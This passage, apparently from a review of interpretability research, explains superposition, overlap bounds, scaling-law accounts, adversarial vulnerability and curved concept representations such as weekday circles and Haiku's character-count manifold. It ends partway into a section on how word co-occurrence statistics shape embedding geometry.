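Lloyd Welch proved in 1974 how small the overlaps can be. For n vectors of length one in m dimensions, with n larger than m, the largest overlap between two of them is at least

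√((n − m) / (m(n − 1)))

The proof puts all the dot products wᵢ·wⱼ into an n × n matrix G. Its diagonal entries are 1, so its eigenvalues add up to n. At most m of them are nonzero because the vectors have only m coordinates, so their squares add up to at least n²/m. The squared entries of G have the same sum. Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal leaves at least n²/m − n = n(n − m)/m for the squares of the other n(n − 1) entries. The largest squared overlap is at least their average, which is at least (n − m)/(m(n − 1)). For three vectors in a plane, the largest overlap must therefore be at least 1/2 in absolute value, and vectors 120 degrees apart attain this bound.

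For 50,000 vectors, roughly the size of GPT-2's vocabulary, the bound is about 0.031 in 1,024 dimensions and 0.015 in 4,096. The corresponding angles are 88.2 and 89.1 degrees, so a large set of directions can still be almost perpendicular.

When the number of directions n is much larger than the width m, the factor (n − m)/(n − 1) is close to 1, so the minimum average squared overlap is close to 1/m. Random directions do about as well. If the axes are turned so that one of two random unit vectors lies along the first axis, their overlap is the other vector's first coordinate. The squares of that vector's m coordinates add up to 1, so each is 1/m on average. Quadrupling the width therefore reduces the average squared overlap to a quarter.

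Small overlaps add up when many features are present at once. If k features have the value 1 and their overlaps with a further feature are random, the interference in reading that feature is typically about √(k/m). With 100 features present, this is 0.31 in 1,024 dimensions and 0.16 in 4,096. The number of features present at once matters much more than the number n that the model can store. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear readout that works for every combination of k features needs a width that grows nearly as k², but only as the logarithm of n. A method that searches for the sparsest explanation of h can work with a width proportional to k log(n/k).

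### Overlap as an explanation of scaling laws

The loss of language models falls roughly as a power of their size, a pattern known as a scaling law. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, propose that the 1/m fall in squared overlap is an important cause of this pattern.

Liu and colleagues trained toy models on 10,240 features, some much more frequent than others, and used weight decay to control how many features the models stored. Ordinary weight decay shrank the vectors of rare features towards zero, so the models kept mainly the most frequent ones, which the researchers call weak superposition. Negative weight decay, which pushes every vector towards length one, made the models store all the features with overlaps, which they call strong superposition. Both conditions used the same data, so the difference in the toy models' loss comes from the change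 in weight decay that produced the two geometries.

Under weak superposition, the loss comes from the features the model drops. A model of width m drops all features after the m-th most common. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the total frequency of the dropped features is roughly proportional to 1/m^(α−1). For α = 1.2, doubling the width then removes only 13% of the loss. The loss follows a power law only if the frequencies do. Under strong superposition, the loss comes from interference. It fell roughly as 1/m whether the frequencies dropped exponentially, linearly or as a power of the rank, except on very uneven data. When α exceeded about 1.5, it fell faster, roughly as 1/m^(2(α−1)).

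Liu and colleagues then looked at four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each vocabulary token as a feature and its unembedding vector as that feature's direction. The average squared overlap between these vectors, scaled to length one, fell roughly as 1/m. Token frequencies followed a power law with α close to 1, for which the toy model predicts a loss proportional to 1/m. They fitted the measured losses with

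L = C/mᵃ + L₀

where L₀ depends on the model family and the test data but not on the width. The fit gave a = 0.91 ± 0.04, so doubling the width removes about 47% of the part of the loss that depends on it. From published results for DeepMind's Chinchilla models, they inferred a similar exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, found that strong superposition requires a minimum width even without deliberate weight decay. They trained toy models on 10,000 equally frequent features, of which 50 were present on average. Below a critical width, models stored some features and gave the others almost no vector, although nothing in the data distinguished them, and extra width barely lowered the loss. Above the critical width, every feature had a vector and the loss fell as 1/m, where m is the width. The critical width grows as E log(n/E), where n is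 the total number of features and E is the average number present. It was higher when some features were more frequent than others.

The match with language models has several weak points. Tokens are a questionable stand-in for features, since a model must also represent facts, syntax and intentions that no single token expresses. The overlaps were measured only in the output layer, and Shi and colleagues note that this leaves out the intermediate layers. Larger models in these families are also deeper, so the fitted exponent includes any effect of the extra layers. Liu and colleagues argue that the contributions from width and depth should shrink at similar rates when the two are well balanced, but they did not measure the contributions separately. An exponent near 1 can also arise without superposition. Liu and colleagues cite a theory that gets 1/m by averaging noise over many parameters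 that do the same job, although they think it applies mainly to networks with excess capacity.

Katta (2024), in *On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition*, concludes that either transformers of equal size but different shape learn different features, or superposition within a layer is not a complete account of how features are represented. Earlier scaling experiments found that, for a fixed number of parameters, loss hardly depends on whether a transformer is wide and shallow or narrow and deep. Parameter count is roughly proportional to width squared times the number of layers, so a model with twice the width has a quarter of the layers and half as many neurons in total. If both models learn the same features, the wide one has to pack twice as many into each neuron. But how tightly features can be packed depends on how sparse they are, which is a property of the data and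 so the same for both models. The calculation divides the features evenly among the layers, whereas the running sum in a transformer can carry one feature through many layers. Even so, it is hard to see how width alone could determine loss when shape hardly affects it.

### Frequent tasks that overwrite rare ones

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) offer a rival explanation in *Why Larger Models Learn More*. They argue that small models fail to learn rare tasks because training on frequent tasks keeps undoing what the models have learned about the rare ones. They also use the word "interference", but to mean a conflict between training updates rather than an error in reading a feature.

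In one toy setting, a network of width N learns 32 regression tasks, some much rarer than others. Its feature directions are perpendicular by construction, so it has no superposition. The best network of this kind keeps the N features with the highest frequency times contribution to the task. A narrow network can briefly learn a rare task's features, but updates from frequent tasks then erase them. A wider network has already learned the frequent tasks well, so their updates are weak and the rare task's features survive until its next examples arrive.

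Huang and colleagues tested this on OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 210 billion tokens. They inserted two made-up tasks, comparison and modular addition, into the ordinary training text, using 100 random tokens to stand for the items. The rate ranged from about 1,000 examples per batch to one every ten batches. Larger models learned the tasks when examples were much rarer, and they solved examples they had not seen. The hidden states of smaller models also contained less of the structure needed for the tasks.

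Timing mattered as well as frequency. One example of the comparison task in every batch gave a lower loss than 100 examples in every hundredth batch, although the totals were equal. Overwriting between batches would explain this difference, but a storage limit alone would not. The training updates were also consistent with overwriting. In the neurons most involved in the comparison task, updates from ordinary text had an average cosine of 0.10 with the task's own update direction in the 20-million-parameter model, but this varied widely between batches. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the average was almost exactly zero.

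Under strong superposition, a small model stores rare features but reads them with more error, whereas in the account of Huang and colleagues it never retains them. Both accounts could be right about different things, since a model may have a vector for every token and still fail to learn rare tasks. Huang and colleagues present theirs as complementary to explanations based on what a model can represent. The experiments on OLMo deliberately varied both task frequency and model size, so they are stronger evidence than a fit to finished models, but they cover two artificial tasks and no model above 4 billion parameters. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) extends the superposition account to training time in another toy model, where mixing features together makes the network learn them at more similar speeds.

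### Small changes that mislead a network

An image classifier may mistake a truck for a car after a change to the image too small for a person to notice. Elhage and colleagues suggested that superposition contributes to such adversarial errors. On ordinary inputs, few features are present and they interfere little with each other. An unusual input can make many small overlaps shift the same reading in the same direction. The tests of this idea used toy networks and image classifiers, so they do not show that it holds for language models.

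Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained small networks to sort inputs into classes through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. The changes that misled the networks closely matched those predicted from the overlaps between class directions, with cosines of 0.92 to 0.97. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, the directions became perpendicular and none of 1,000 attempts to mislead the networks succeeded. At a fixed width, adding classes made the networks steadily easier to mislead.

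The same account explains why one change to an input can fool several networks. When the input features were uncorrelated, networks with different random starting weights arranged their directions differently, and only 5% of successful changes carried over from one network to another. When strong correlations in the data forced every network into nearly the same arrangement, 98% carried over.

For image transformers, the evidence is that the pattern of overlaps in the output layer correlates with the pattern of errors. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, this correlation was 0.89 when the last hidden layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Narrowing the layer also cut ordinary accuracy from 89% to 59%, although a different type of network showed the same trend in overlap with less loss of accuracy. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough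 to cause such errors but may not be necessary.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) suggests that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In toy models with 100 features and 20 dimensions, making the features sparser increased both superposition and vulnerability. Training the models to withstand adversarial changes reduced superposition. But models that stored features as pairs of opposite directions were less vulnerable than the overall trend predicted, so the arrangement of the directions matters as well as their number.

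Gorton and Lewis could not measure or change superposition directly in ResNet18, a standard image network, so they used the error of sparse autoencoders as a proxy. They found that the autoencoders reconstructed the hidden states of more robust networks more accurately. Shi and colleagues point to a study that instead estimated the number of features in use, and this estimate sometimes rose as networks became more robust. The two proxies give conflicting results, so it is still unclear how important superposition is in large image networks.

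### Evidence from language models

A language model's unembedding vectors unavoidably overlap. Llama 3 8B, for example, has more than 128,000 of them in 4,096 dimensions, so they cannot all be orthogonal. Nobody has a complete list of the features in the middle layers, so the evidence for overlap there is indirect.

If later layers filter out interference, they should respond strongly to a genuine feature and weakly to a mixture of several. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) reports this pattern in six models with about 2 to 9 billion parameters. Each candidate feature, such as a language, gender, sentiment or verb tense, had a direction computed from the difference between two sets of texts. Changing a hidden state along one of these directions affected later layers more than changing it along a mixture of them. Filtering would explain this result, but another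 possible reason is that real texts vary more along the single-feature directions, so training had more opportunity to make the model sensitive to them.

Overlap also makes steering less precise. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) explains that changing one feature of a hidden state can also change the influence of features with similar directions. The same effect appears in the four-word example above, where the probe vector for gender also changed language.

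*Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct link between overlap and wrong answers. It tests whether the angle between two concepts predicts that a model will fail to combine them. One task used two-step questions, such as the birth year of *1984*'s author, and included only those whose steps the model could answer separately. For each step, the researchers took the hidden state at the last token and subtracted the average for similar prompts, because the raw angles mostly reflected the type of prompt. They then ranked the combined questions by the absolute cosine between the two vectors, without running the model on those questions.

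Models were less accurate on questions with more overlap. In Llama 3.2 3B, the correlation between overlap and accuracy was −0.855 across groups of questions, and OLMo 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B showed similar trends. The correlation is probably weaker for individual questions.

The other task tested facts in different languages. Lu and colleagues represented a fact by its English hidden state and a language by a set of directions computed from 1,200 passages. In Llama 3.2 3B, greater overlap between the two predicted more errors in every language tested. The same was true of the two larger models, except for Chinese in Qwen, perhaps because that model learned many facts directly in Chinese.

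These results show that geometry can predict failures on new questions, but Lu and colleagues did not change the angles to see whether the answers improved. Something else could therefore explain the link between the angles and the failures. For example, facts that are rare in the training data might both lie closer to the language directions and be harder to recall. Lu and colleagues checked that command length and training statistics did not explain the link in small transformers trained on made-up commands such as "jump left twice", but they did not report equivalent checks for the two-step questions.

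Ranking by absolute cosine also treats all overlap as harmful, but overlap can help when features occur together. Suppose two features always occur together and their directions have a cosine of 1/2. If both vectors have squared length 2/3, each feature's reading is 2/3 from its own vector plus 1/3 from the other, which gives the correct value of 1. Perpendicular vectors would need squared length 1. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows in small networks that correlated features can reinforce one another in this way. Arranging features by how often they occur together produced clusters and circles like those in language models.

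## Concepts as curves and surfaces

Overlap between directions can help a network when the features occur together, and for ordered concepts the overlap can follow the order. Monday has more in common with Tuesday than with Thursday, so a model might give neighbouring days, including Sunday and Monday, similar vectors. The seven vectors then form a ring, which the statistics of ordinary text seem to favour. Researchers have found rings, spirals and curved surfaces in many language models, and some now argue that these shapes explain behaviour better than single directions do.

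### Directions, subspaces, manifolds and clusters

A representation manifold is a curve or surface in representation space along which a feature's value varies smoothly. The symbol φ(z) denotes the average hidden state of texts in which the feature has the value z. The points φ(z) form a manifold if a small change in z moves φ(z) only a little and different values of z give different points.

| Structure | Shape | What a position on it gives | Example |
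| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direction | Straight line | An amount, from less to more | Formality of a text |
| Subspace | Plane, or a flat space with more dimensions | Any combination of amounts | Gender and language together |
| Manifold | Curve or curved surface | A value with similar neighbours | Day of the week |
| Clusters | Separate groups of points | A category without an order | Season of a birthday |

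A straight line is the simplest manifold, so the first and third rows overlap. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) lists shapes found in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, with ages and temperatures on lines, days on a circle, years on a helix and colours on a bowl-shaped surface. Claiming that a model has a circle for weekdays is stronger than claiming that it has a plane for them, because the plane containing the circle also includes its centre, where no weekday lies.

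Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Shape Happens*, built a method for choosing among shapes. Each candidate comes with a formula for how far apart two values should be. If δ is the gap between two dates as a fraction of a year, the distance on a circle is

2 sin(π · min(δ, 1 − δ))

which puts 31 December next to 1 January. The method searches for a linear projection of the hidden states that reproduces these distances, and then measures the mismatch on held-out examples. In small Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, calendar dates fitted a circle. Time intervals fitted a line with a logarithmic scale, on which the step from days to weeks is about as long as the step from months to years.

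The shape also depended on the question. After similar sentences about dates, the hidden states at the end of the prompt lay on a circle when the model had to say who came first, but in clusters when it had to say who was born in spring. Many data sets fitted several shapes about equally well. The fits were poor when the labels were shuffled, so the ties are not due to the method fitting anything it is given. Tiblias and colleagues suggest that models may hold several valid shapes at once.

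They also added random noise to the subspaces they had found. In Llama 3.2 3B, noise in as few as two dimensions lowered accuracy, while noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. The model therefore uses these subspaces. But the noise moves points in every direction within the subspace, so this experiment cannot show that the circle itself matters.

### Adding days on a circle

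Number the days from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6 and place them on a circle, 360/7 ≈ 51.4 degrees apart:

φ(d) = (cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7))

Moving four days ahead is then a rotation by 4 × 360/7 ≈ 205.7 degrees, which takes Monday to Friday. The same rotation takes Friday to 411.4 degrees, which is equivalent to 51.4 degrees, the angle for Tuesday. On a straight line, four days after Friday would be position 8, where there is no day, so the model would need a separate step to wrap round to Tuesday.

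Suppose a toy model takes the dot product of the rotated point with each day's vector, multiplies it by 5 and applies softmax. For "four days after Monday", this gives:

| Day | Angle from the rotated point | Dot product | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Friday | 0° | 1 | 76% |
| Thursday, Saturday | 51.4° | 0.62 | 12% each |
| Wednesday, Sunday | 102.9° | −0.22 | 0.2% each |
| Monday, Tuesday | 154.3° | −0.90 | under 0.01% each |

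In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B which day falls a given number of days after another. The model put most of the probability on the right day and most of the rest on its neighbours. In the 70-billion-parameter version, they grouped questions by how many days the model had to add, from 1–5 up to 16–20. Each group had its own circle, and the circles together formed a rough cylinder. Steering around the circles for larger additions made the answers less certain but kept them in the right order.

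Wrong answers that land on a neighbouring day are weak evidence for rotation, since any arrangement that keeps neighbouring days close would produce them. A better test is to write a point on the circle into the hidden state. Joshua Engels and colleagues did this for days of the week in 2024, and Wurgaft and colleagues describe the results as similar to their own.

### Two ways to add on the same circle

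Ordinary numbers need a shape that also represents size. A helix does this by combining a line with a circle, for example (n, cos(2πn/10), sin(2πn/10)). Here 17 and 27 have the same angle because they share a last digit, but different heights. Several studies have found helices of this kind in language models. *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, describes an addition module in Llama 3.1 8B that works on circles of numbers.

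Even when a circle is clearly present, it does not determine how a model adds. In 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues trained small networks on modular addition, which is addition that wraps round as days of the week do. Some networks multiplied the coordinates of the two inputs, using the identity

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and its counterpart for the sine. This rotates one input by the angle of the other, like the hand of a clock. Other networks only averaged the two points, which gives the midpoint of the line between them. With seven days, four pairs of numbers add up to 4, counting 5 + 6 = 11 as 4:

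| Inputs | Point after multiplying: angle, distance from centre | Point after averaging: angle, distance from centre |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 and 2 | 205.7°, 1 | 102.9°, 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 205.7°, 1 | 102.9°, 0.62 |
| 5 and 6 | 205.7°, 1 | 282.9°, 0.90 |
| 0 and 4 | 205.7°, 1 | 282.9°, 0.22 |

Multiplication sends all four pairs to one point. Averaging spreads them along a line through the centre, because 102.9 and 282.9 degrees are opposite angles, so later layers must map both halves of the line to the same answer. Zhong's team called averaging the pizza method, since each answer corresponds to a pair of opposite slices. Averaging gives a weak signal for inputs nearly opposite each other, such as 0 and 4, so networks that use it combine several circles with different spacings.

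Both kinds of network start from the same circle and can give the same answers, so we can't tell from the circle or the answers which method a network uses, just as we couldn't tell from the picture of the skull how a network drew it. One way to distinguish the methods is to check whether the network's confidence depends on the gap between the inputs.

### Counting characters in a line

The most complete account of a model computing with curves concerns line breaks. Emails, old articles and court rulings often have lines of a fixed maximum width. To predict the breaks, a model must track how many characters each line contains, even though it receives only tokens. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model predicted the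 breaks with high probability.

For each count from 1 to 150, researchers averaged the hidden states after an early layer. Six directions captured 95% of the variation among these averages, which followed a winding curve resembling a helix. A linear probe still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985 (1 is perfect), so a successful linear probe does not show that the model represents a quantity along a straight line.

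Gurnee and colleagues explain the curve as a compromise. Representing 150 counts with vectors at right angles to each other would take 150 dimensions. Placing them all along one direction would require either very long vectors for the high counts, which normalisation makes a poor solution, or neighbours too close to tell apart. A winding curve in six dimensions keeps the vectors similar in length and the neighbours distinct. It also causes some interference, because the cosine between the vectors for two counts falls below zero as the counts get further apart and then rises again.

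The curve also makes comparison possible. Suppose a toy model places both the current count i and the line width k on a circle, at two degrees per character. An attention head can rotate the count by ten degrees when it computes the query and leave the width unchanged when it computes the key. The match between them is

cos(2° · (i + 5 − k))

which is highest when exactly five characters remain, whatever the width. If i and k were plain numbers on a line, the head could only multiply them. A line with 45 of 80 characters used would then score 45 × 80 = 3,600, and one with 45 of 50 used would score 2,250, although the second is much closer to its end.

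In Haiku, a head of this kind attends from the current token to an earlier line break, where the model stores the line width. Before the head applies its matrices, the vectors for count and width have a cosine of at most about 0.25. Afterwards, the cosine is almost 1 for widths slightly larger than the count, whereas a random head in the same layer shows almost no such pattern. These cosines depend on the coordinates chosen for queries and keys, as Yao and colleagues' argument implies. The attention weights, which are independent of that choice, also peaked when a certain number of characters remained.

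One such head is not enough, because its output is similar when 5 or 17 characters remain. Haiku has several, each most sensitive to a different range, and their sum separates all the values. Near the end of the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word vary in almost perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit on the line from words that do not. On real text, this boundary predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the error comes from the model's uncertainty about the next word.

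To test whether the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues removed the six-dimensional subspace. This greatly increased the model's error when the next token was a line break, and had little effect otherwise. They also used a prompt with 42 characters on its last line and a limit of 50, so that "aluminum" would not fit. Replacing the average vector for 42 with that for another count changed whether the model broke the line. These results are good evidence that the model uses particular points on the curve, and the analysis of the heads explains why the arrangement of those points matters.

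The researchers also used this analysis to find a failure. Some of the counting heads attend to the characters "@@", which separate sections in a common format for listing changes to code. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminium prompt without changing the line's length, the heads attended to it as well as to the line break, and the model became much less likely to predict a new line. Most of the 180 two-character insertions tested had a moderate effect, and the few that severely disrupted the prediction mostly resembled code. Insertions that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to be more disruptive. Geometry explains how the model counts here, but the error arises because the heads start counting from the wrong place.

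### Steering along a curve

Steering vectors may be unreliable partly because they move hidden states in straight lines. On the weekday circle, the straight line from Tuesday to Friday passes close to the centre. At the midpoint of this line, the toy model above gives Wednesday and Thursday a probability of 29% each and spreads the remaining 42% over the other days. At the midpoint of the arc from Tuesday to Friday, it gives Wednesday and Thursday 48% each.

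Wurgaft's team tested this idea in Llama 3.1 8B with four kinds of question, about weekdays, months, letters and ages. An example is "What day is four days after Monday?". They took the hidden state at the last position after layer 28 of 32 and fitted the first curve in three steps:

1. Use PCA to reduce the hidden states to 64 numbers.
2. Average the hidden states of all questions with the same correct answer, which gives seven points for weekdays.
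3. Draw a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, called a spline, through every average. The curve closes into a loop for weekdays and months and stays open for letters and ages.

The second curve describes the outputs. For each question, they recorded the probability of each possible answer and a single probability for everything else, then averaged these distributions over questions with the same correct answer. They measured the difference between distributions p and q by the Hellinger distance, ‖√p − √q‖/√2, and drew a spline through the square roots of the averaged distributions.

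If the curves match, answers that are far apart along one should also be far apart along the other. The first two rows of the table show the correlation with distance along the output curve.

| | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distance along the hidden-state curve | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Straight-line distance between hidden states | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
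| Deviation from the output curve, steering along the hidden-state curve | 0.34 | 0.36 | 2.42 | 5.21 |
| Deviation from the output curve, steering in a straight line | 0.93 | 1.09 | 6.95 | 13.49 |
| Fit of the path recovered from outputs to the hidden-state curve (R²) | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Fit of a straight line to the hidden-state curve (R²) | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

The correlations pass the coordinate test, because multiplying all the distances by the same factor does not change them. But they are weaker evidence of similar shape than they appear, because distance along a curve does not depend on how the curve bends. Evenly spaced points on a line, an arc and a helix have the same relative distances along them. Distances along two curves through the same ordered values will therefore correlate strongly whenever the values are similarly spaced. For weekdays, months and letters,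 the comparison also included points that the researchers had interpolated between the averages with splines.

The interventions are stronger evidence. For up to 50 pairs of answers per task, such as Tuesday and Friday, the researchers replaced the hidden state with 50 points between the two averages and recorded the output for 16 prompts. The probability moved through the days in order along the curve, but jumped between days that are not neighbours along the straight line. Near the middle of the line, unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any single answer. The deviations in the table are the summed distances of the outputs from the output curve, and steering along the curve reduced them by a factor of 2.8 on average.

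The comparison put straight-line steering at some disadvantage. Steering along the curve changed only the 64 PCA numbers and kept the rest of the prompt's hidden state, whereas straight-line steering replaced the entire hidden state with a mixture of averages. Some of the damage from straight-line steering may therefore come from losing information about the prompt rather than from the straight path itself. Testing a straight line within the same 64 dimensions would separate the two causes.

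The researchers also worked backwards, choosing a path along the output curve and searching for hidden states that would produce it. The search started from the straight line and moved towards the hidden-state curve, though less successfully for ages. For three tasks, it included a small penalty that kept the vectors close in length to the end points, which may favour a path that bends around the centre. The search for weekdays had no such penalty and worked about as well as the searches for months and letters.

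Together, the two directions of steering show that the last few layers turn movement along this curve into an orderly change of answer. They do not show that curves govern reasoning, because in all four tasks the concept is itself the next token, and layer 28 is close to the output, where hidden states and token probabilities are closely linked anyway. For letters and ages, the method also requires the order of the values in advance. The splines pass through averages, and individual hidden states may lie some distance from them. The concepts that Wurgaft and colleagues list as still to test include refusal, flattery and quantities that a model computes on the way to its answer.

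### Belief states

For weekdays, researchers found the circle first and explained it afterwards. Another line of work calculates the shape before looking inside the model. It uses artificial text from a machine with hidden states of its own, meaning internal conditions that the reader of the text cannot see. (Everywhere else, "hidden state" keeps its meaning of a vector inside the transformer.)

Take a machine with three conditions, A, B and C. At each step, it prints the letter of its condition with probability 0.8 and each other letter with probability 0.1. It then stays in the same condition with probability 0.8 or moves to each of the others with probability 0.1. A reader who knows these rules can use Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of the three conditions after every letter:

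| Text so far | Probability of A, B, C before the next letter |
| --- | --- |
| (none) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| a | 0.66, 0.17, 0.17 |
| aa | 0.76, 0.12, 0.12 |
| ab | 0.31, 0.53, 0.15 |

Each row is a belief state. Because the three numbers add up to one, every text corresponds to a point in a triangle, and the machine's rules determine the pattern the points form. For a three-condition machine called Mess3, this pattern is a fractal, with detail at every scale. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reports that linear regression recovered this fractal from the hidden states of a transformer trained to predict Mess3's output. The fractal emerged gradually over training.

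This is a strong result on the third test, because the shape was predicted from the data alone. It is less clear whether the result shows that the model represents hidden conditions. In the example, the probability that the next letter is "a" equals 0.1 + 0.7 × the probability of A, so a model that had learned only next-letter probabilities would have the same triangle on a different scale. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, note a similar one-to-one match in their experiments.

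They asked how a model represents several machines at once. They ran five machines in parallel, each needing two numbers for its belief state, and merged the five outputs into one token, so the model received only a single stream of tokens drawn from 433 possible symbols. A belief state over every combination of conditions needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 numbers. But if the machines are independent, the probability of any combination is the product of the five machines' probabilities, so 5 × 2 = 10 numbers are enough.

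The trained transformers used the smaller form. About 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in their hidden states, and each machine had its own subspace, nearly perpendicular to the others. This was also true of a model with 480 dimensions, which had room for all 242. Shai and colleagues then replaced some tokens with random ones. This makes beliefs about the machines depend on one another, so the best predictions need more than ten numbers. Models still reached about ten dimensions within hundreds of steps, and under heavier noise they later expanded to more dimensions.

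The finding gives some support to the view, which Kumar and colleagues doubt in general, that ordinary training can produce orderly representations. Its authors present it as a reason for optimism. But the machines were independent parts by construction, and natural text may not divide so neatly. The main models also had four layers, and the main experiments used sequences of eight tokens.

Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, extended the work to machines that respond to each other's outputs and tested whether the model uses the subspaces. They replaced the part of the hidden state that held the belief about one machine with the corresponding part from another text. The model's predictions moved about 98% of the way to those that were correct for the new belief, and partial replacements gave intermediate predictions. This steering was ineffective for some other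 pairs of machines, so the result is not general even for artificial data.

### Ordered quantities without a clean curve

If curves were the standard way to represent order, they should appear for most ordered quantities. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, checked this with four tasks in Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion parameters) and Qwen3 4B. They averaged the hidden states for each value and counted how many PCA directions captured 90% of the variation among the averages. One task, position in a table, has two quantities:

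| Quantity | Probe on new examples | Directions needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nesting depth of brackets | 53–57% accuracy | 1 |
| Column in a table | 98–99.6% accuracy | 1 |
| Indentation of Python code | 94–95% accuracy | 2–3 |
| Row in a table | 75–82% accuracy | 1–4 |
| Size of a number (power of ten) | R² of 0.54–0.69 | 4–5 |

Only brackets and columns consistently gave one dominant direction. Numbers had no clear progression, although a probe could partly recover their size. Bassi and Tomar suggest that clean curves appear when a token alone determines the value, and that shapes are messier when the value is spread over several positions or tied to meaning.

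The bracket result is weaker than it first appears. In the smaller Gemma, the averages for depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical and only depth 0 stood apart. A single outlier can make one direction dominate, so this looks more like two clusters than a counting curve. A closing bracket can also occur at any depth, so it is hard to see how the token alone could determine the value.

Attention heads also differed between models. In Qwen, the heads that most changed the arrangement of the averages for indentation largely preserved their order, as in Haiku's character counting, but the corresponding heads for numbers did not. Replacing the three main directions with those of another value sharply reduced the probes' scores, while replacing random directions usually had almost no effect. This locates the information that the probes read, but the study did not measure whether the models' own output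 changed.

### One curve, many features

Each feature in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary is a single direction, so features can describe a curve only in pieces. In Haiku, ten features covered the 150 character counts. Each was active over a range of counts, usually together with one neighbour, and the ranges were wider at higher counts. Combined in this way, the ten directions approximate the curve well.

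Other curves are harder to recognise from the autoencoder features on them. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks*, from May 2026, shows a curve that arranges words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", with "door" at one end and "wire" at the other. The features on this curve have automatic labels such as words beginning with "Hor", the word "Corporate" and party names in legal opinions, none of which mentions rhyme.

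Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* distinguishes three outcomes in experiments on artificial shapes. A dictionary may give each point its own feature (shattering), describe the entire shape with a few shared features (compact capture), or use a moderate number of overlapping features (dilution). Goodfire saw dilution in real models. To recover the curves, it grouped features that were active on the same hidden states and examined the space each group spans. This method found many curves in Llama 3.1 8B without a predefined list of concepts.

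This matters for any study that treats dictionary entries as a model's basic concepts. A feature labelled "extreme heat", for example, may be one end of a temperature curve, and steering with it alone may push the hidden state off that curve. Dictionaries are still useful for identifying the quantities a model represents. Gurnee's team began with probes and made little progress until dictionary features showed that line width and character count were separate quantities.

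### The case for neural geometry

Goodfire calls the evidence for curved structure "abundant and undeniable", citing models of language, images and genomes. Its central claim is that "geometric structures are the data structures of neural networks". The company argues that one cannot understand a network's computations without knowing the shapes they work on, just as someone who did not know what bits were could learn something about how a laptop sorts numbers but could not understand it fully. It says that with a full understanding of both the shapes and the computations, "we could know exactly when models will fail".

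The way Haiku handles line breaks supports the first part of this argument, because describing the heads as rotating one curve onto another is much simpler than listing interacting features. Gurnee's team calls the extra work of the feature-only description a "complexity tax". But they call their success "an existence proof more than a general recipe", since it relied on a quantity they could label for every token. For a concept such as persuasion, nobody knows what the axes of the curve would be.

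Like a data structure, a shape does not determine the algorithm behind it. A sorted list does not show which program sorted it, and the two methods of modular addition both use a circle. Goodfire accepts that researchers must also learn how networks operate on these shapes. It also calls linear models "surprisingly powerful" and expects steering vectors to work well wherever the underlying geometry is linear. Whether a curve adds anything to a direction therefore has to be tested for each concept.

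The claim that geometry explains failures has the least support so far. Researchers found the "@@" error by knowing which characters the counting heads attend to, and steering along curves shows how outputs change when researchers move a hidden state. To predict when a model will go wrong on ordinary text, they would need to detect, before the model answers, that a hidden state has left its curve or landed at the wrong point on it, and then check whether those cases match the model's mistakes.

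## How the training data shapes the space

GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 differ in size, age and developer, but all three represent the days of the week in a circle. All three were also trained on large amounts of human writing, so the circle may reflect patterns in that writing. The circle can still affect performance, because later layers may use it, as the steering experiments on weekdays suggest. But if the statistics of text are enough to produce a shape, good and bad models will both have it, and the shape alone cannot explain why one performs better.

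### From word pairs to vectors

Word2vec learns only from which words occur near each other, which makes it simple enough to analyse exactly. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the geometry of such vectors from a table of co-occurrence. P_ij is the probability that a randomly drawn pair of nearby words consists of i and j, and P_i is the overall probability of word i. For unrelated words, P_ij equals P_iP_j, so the table records the deviation from that:

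M_ij = (P_ij − P_iP_j) / ½(P_ij + P_iP_j)

The entry is 0 if a pair occurs together as often as chance predicts and 1 if it occurs together three times that often. It always lies between −2 and 2.

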